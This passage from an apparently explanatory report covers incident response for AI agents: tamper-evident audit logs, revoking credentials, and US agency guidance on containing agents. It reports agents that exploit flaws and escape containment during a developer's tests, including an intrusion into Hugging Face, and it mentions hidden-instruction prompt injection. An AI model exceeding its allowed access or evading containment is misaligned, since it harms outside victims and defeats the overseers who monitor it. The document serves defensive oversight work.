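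| Effect | Delivered, with 340 raw invoice rows | Whether the attempt succeeded and what it changed |

The last field shows whether a leak was blocked or completed. If the log showed only that the agent had asked to send a file, responders might spend hours on an attempt that a control had already stopped. OpenAI also recommends recording the relevant context and policy, and linking the entries to existing security logs. An access gateway can record what the agent attempted and with what authority, the machine's logs can show the machine's state at the time, and the harness can often show the purpose of the attempt.

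In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested how much the contents of the log matter. They ran 240 multi-step tests, half with planted faults such as a hidden instruction, a reused approval or a user's restriction that the harness had dropped.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Honest runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
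| Standard records of each stage of a run | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Full records of text sources, approvals, and changes to the prompt and memory | 98.3% | 0% |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the full records, so real deployments would probably do worse than 98.3%. The low figure for tool calls is more informative. Many of the faults happened between calls, for instance when the harness shortened the prompt and dropped a restriction, so a log of calls alone did not record the cause.

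Approvals missing from the logs also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which old agent logs were replayed through a monitor. The monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. They also recommend counting how often the agent uses each approval, since an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash might carry out an approved payment twice.

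The agent must not be able to edit the log. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes each record to a separate store and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous record. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. The hashes don't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store, which matters if an outside victim has to rely on that operator's records.

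The text records averaged 524 bytes each, so a thousand of them take up only about half a megabyte. Screenshots from an agent that operates a computer could take up hundreds of megabytes or more over the same number of steps.

### Stopping a run and revoking its credentials

A company has to stop a run and revoke its credentials separately, because other services accept the credentials whether or not the agent is still running. If the accounts agent gives a file-transfer service a token and the company then shuts the agent down, the service may keep copying files until the token expires. If the company instead revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can no longer fetch files with that token, but it can still process and send the files it already has.

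OpenAI's advice implies roughly the following sequence for a serious incident:

1. Stop the run, including its sub-agents and any work it has handed to other services.
2. Prevent the harness from obtaining new credentials for the task.
3. Revoke the existing credentials and notify the services that accept them.
4. Check that those services now refuse them, and find out whether any data has already left.

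Stopping a harmful chain may require several parties to act. A model provider can cut off the agent's access to the model, but this does not cancel a database password that the deployer issued. A tool owner can revoke its own tokens, but the agent can still use its other tools. Usually only the deployer can coordinate all four steps.

OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority involved so that other work can continue. A company can do this only if it knows what each credential is for. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, advises companies to list their agents' roles, keys and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. They should also work out which systems they can isolate without disrupting their main services, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

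Automation can speed up these steps, but OpenAI would limit it to containment actions with bounded effects that people have approved in advance. Suspending one agent's token is a good candidate, unlike shutting down a payment system because a monitor estimates a 2.4% chance of theft. OpenAI also wants companies to document who responds and what must happen before work resumes, and to rehearse their response to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy.

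### The October practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (which sets standards), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages for organisations that train and test the most capable agents. The document says the practices may also apply to deployers. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the government's new term.

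| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; contain and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

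The preparation stage covers many familiar safeguards, such as least privilege, strict lists of allowed network destinations and single-use infrastructure. The agencies also want developers to restrict communication between agents, assume that agents will often find and exploit flaws, and build ways to stop them quickly. Organisations should decide in advance how to rate the severity of incidents, including near-misses. The recovery practice addresses one of the mistakes of July 2026, when OpenAI resumed testing after earlier alerts without having contained its agents.

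The agencies limit the term "control incident" to cases where neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do what it did, so a successful prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of one. Many of the same controls would help against injection, but a company that used this definition for its alerts or reports could miss most of the steered agents it needs to know about.

The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress that month that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI monitors during testing because of the volume of data. Human review of everything is impractical at that volume, so developers need to decide which alerts must reach a person. The guidance gives executives a larger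 role in decisions to pause or restart a project.

It also recommends independent outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. A research group may better understand why a model misbehaved, but a response firm has more experience removing intruders from networks.

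### CISA's advice on faster containment

CISA's next alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns agents that belong to attackers. Dated 30 November and sent to subscribers on 1 December, it reports numerous incidents in which attackers used software that automates stages of an intrusion with AI agents. The targets were federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Anthropic, CISA finds that attackers are using familiar techniques at a new speed and scale. It adds that they can now try a wider variety of routes.

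Much of the advice is standard security work, such as installing updates, limiting permissions and dividing networks into separate parts. For detection, CISA asks organisations to send their logs to a separate system that attackers cannot easily alter. Organisations should look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outbound traffic. These signs can reveal an automated intrusion even when the individual requests look normal.

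To speed up containment, CISA wants organisations to name people who may carry out tested, preapproved actions during an incident. In the ShinyHunters case, attackers took over a cloud environment in about three hours, so an hour spent finding someone with the authority to disconnect a system would have used up about a third of the time available. Testing matters because a hasty shutdown could do more damage than the intruder.

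The FBI followed on 1 December with a six-step approach called Countershift, which also aims to speed up responses and simplify reporting (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Together, Countershift and CISA's alert give potential targets more guidance they can use than the October practices, which were written mainly for developers.

### Victims outside the company

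*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October practices neglect the organisations that other companies' agents might attack, leaving them dangerously exposed.

Under the ten practices, developers should create channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and one practice is coordination with affected parties. But these measures are voluntary, and they depend on the developer recognising that its agent has harmed someone, which OpenAI did only after Hugging Face had removed the intruders. A reporting channel is also of limited use to a victim who can't tell which developer to contact.

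Companies can prepare for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, and a SANS readiness checklist includes whether their response plan covers one. The plan should set out whom to call, what to request from the vendor and what the company owes its own customers. The request should probably include the agent's logs, a list of the credentials and data it obtained, and confirmation that the vendor has stopped every related run. The company still has to revoke its own credentials, because it can't verify from outside that every copy is gone.

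### The privacy cost of wider monitoring

To monitor activity across many accounts, a provider must keep and compare records of its customers' work, almost all of which is honest. Those records may include private code, medical questions or confidential messages. A log of everything an agent read would also let an intruder find it all in one place. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open problem.

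Microsoft warns that privacy-protecting defaults, which collect less data, leave investigators with a thinner record after an incident. OpenAI suggests keeping the identifiers and decisions needed to review an action, but as little of the content as possible. For the file sent to the auditor, the log could keep the file's fingerprint, its destination and the approval. An investigator could then confirm which version the agent sent, but would need the file itself to find out whose details were in it.

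Shah and Kathrotia would store such content separately from the main log, in an encrypted or access-controlled store. They also point out that when text from a session enters an agent's long-term memory, the company has to keep the original for as long as the memory lasts, or it can no longer trace the memory's source. This makes it harder to delete old records on a fixed schedule.

Identifying agents to outsiders raises a similar conflict. A victim wants to know who owns an intruding agent, while honest users may not want every website to know who they are. Shah and Kathrotia cite a national identity system for agents that splits the information linking an agent to its legal owner between two public agencies. Anyone who wants to identify the owner must legally compel both agencies to disclose their part. This protects ordinary users better than a public register would, but the legal process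 is unlikely to finish within the few hours that some of these intrusions take.
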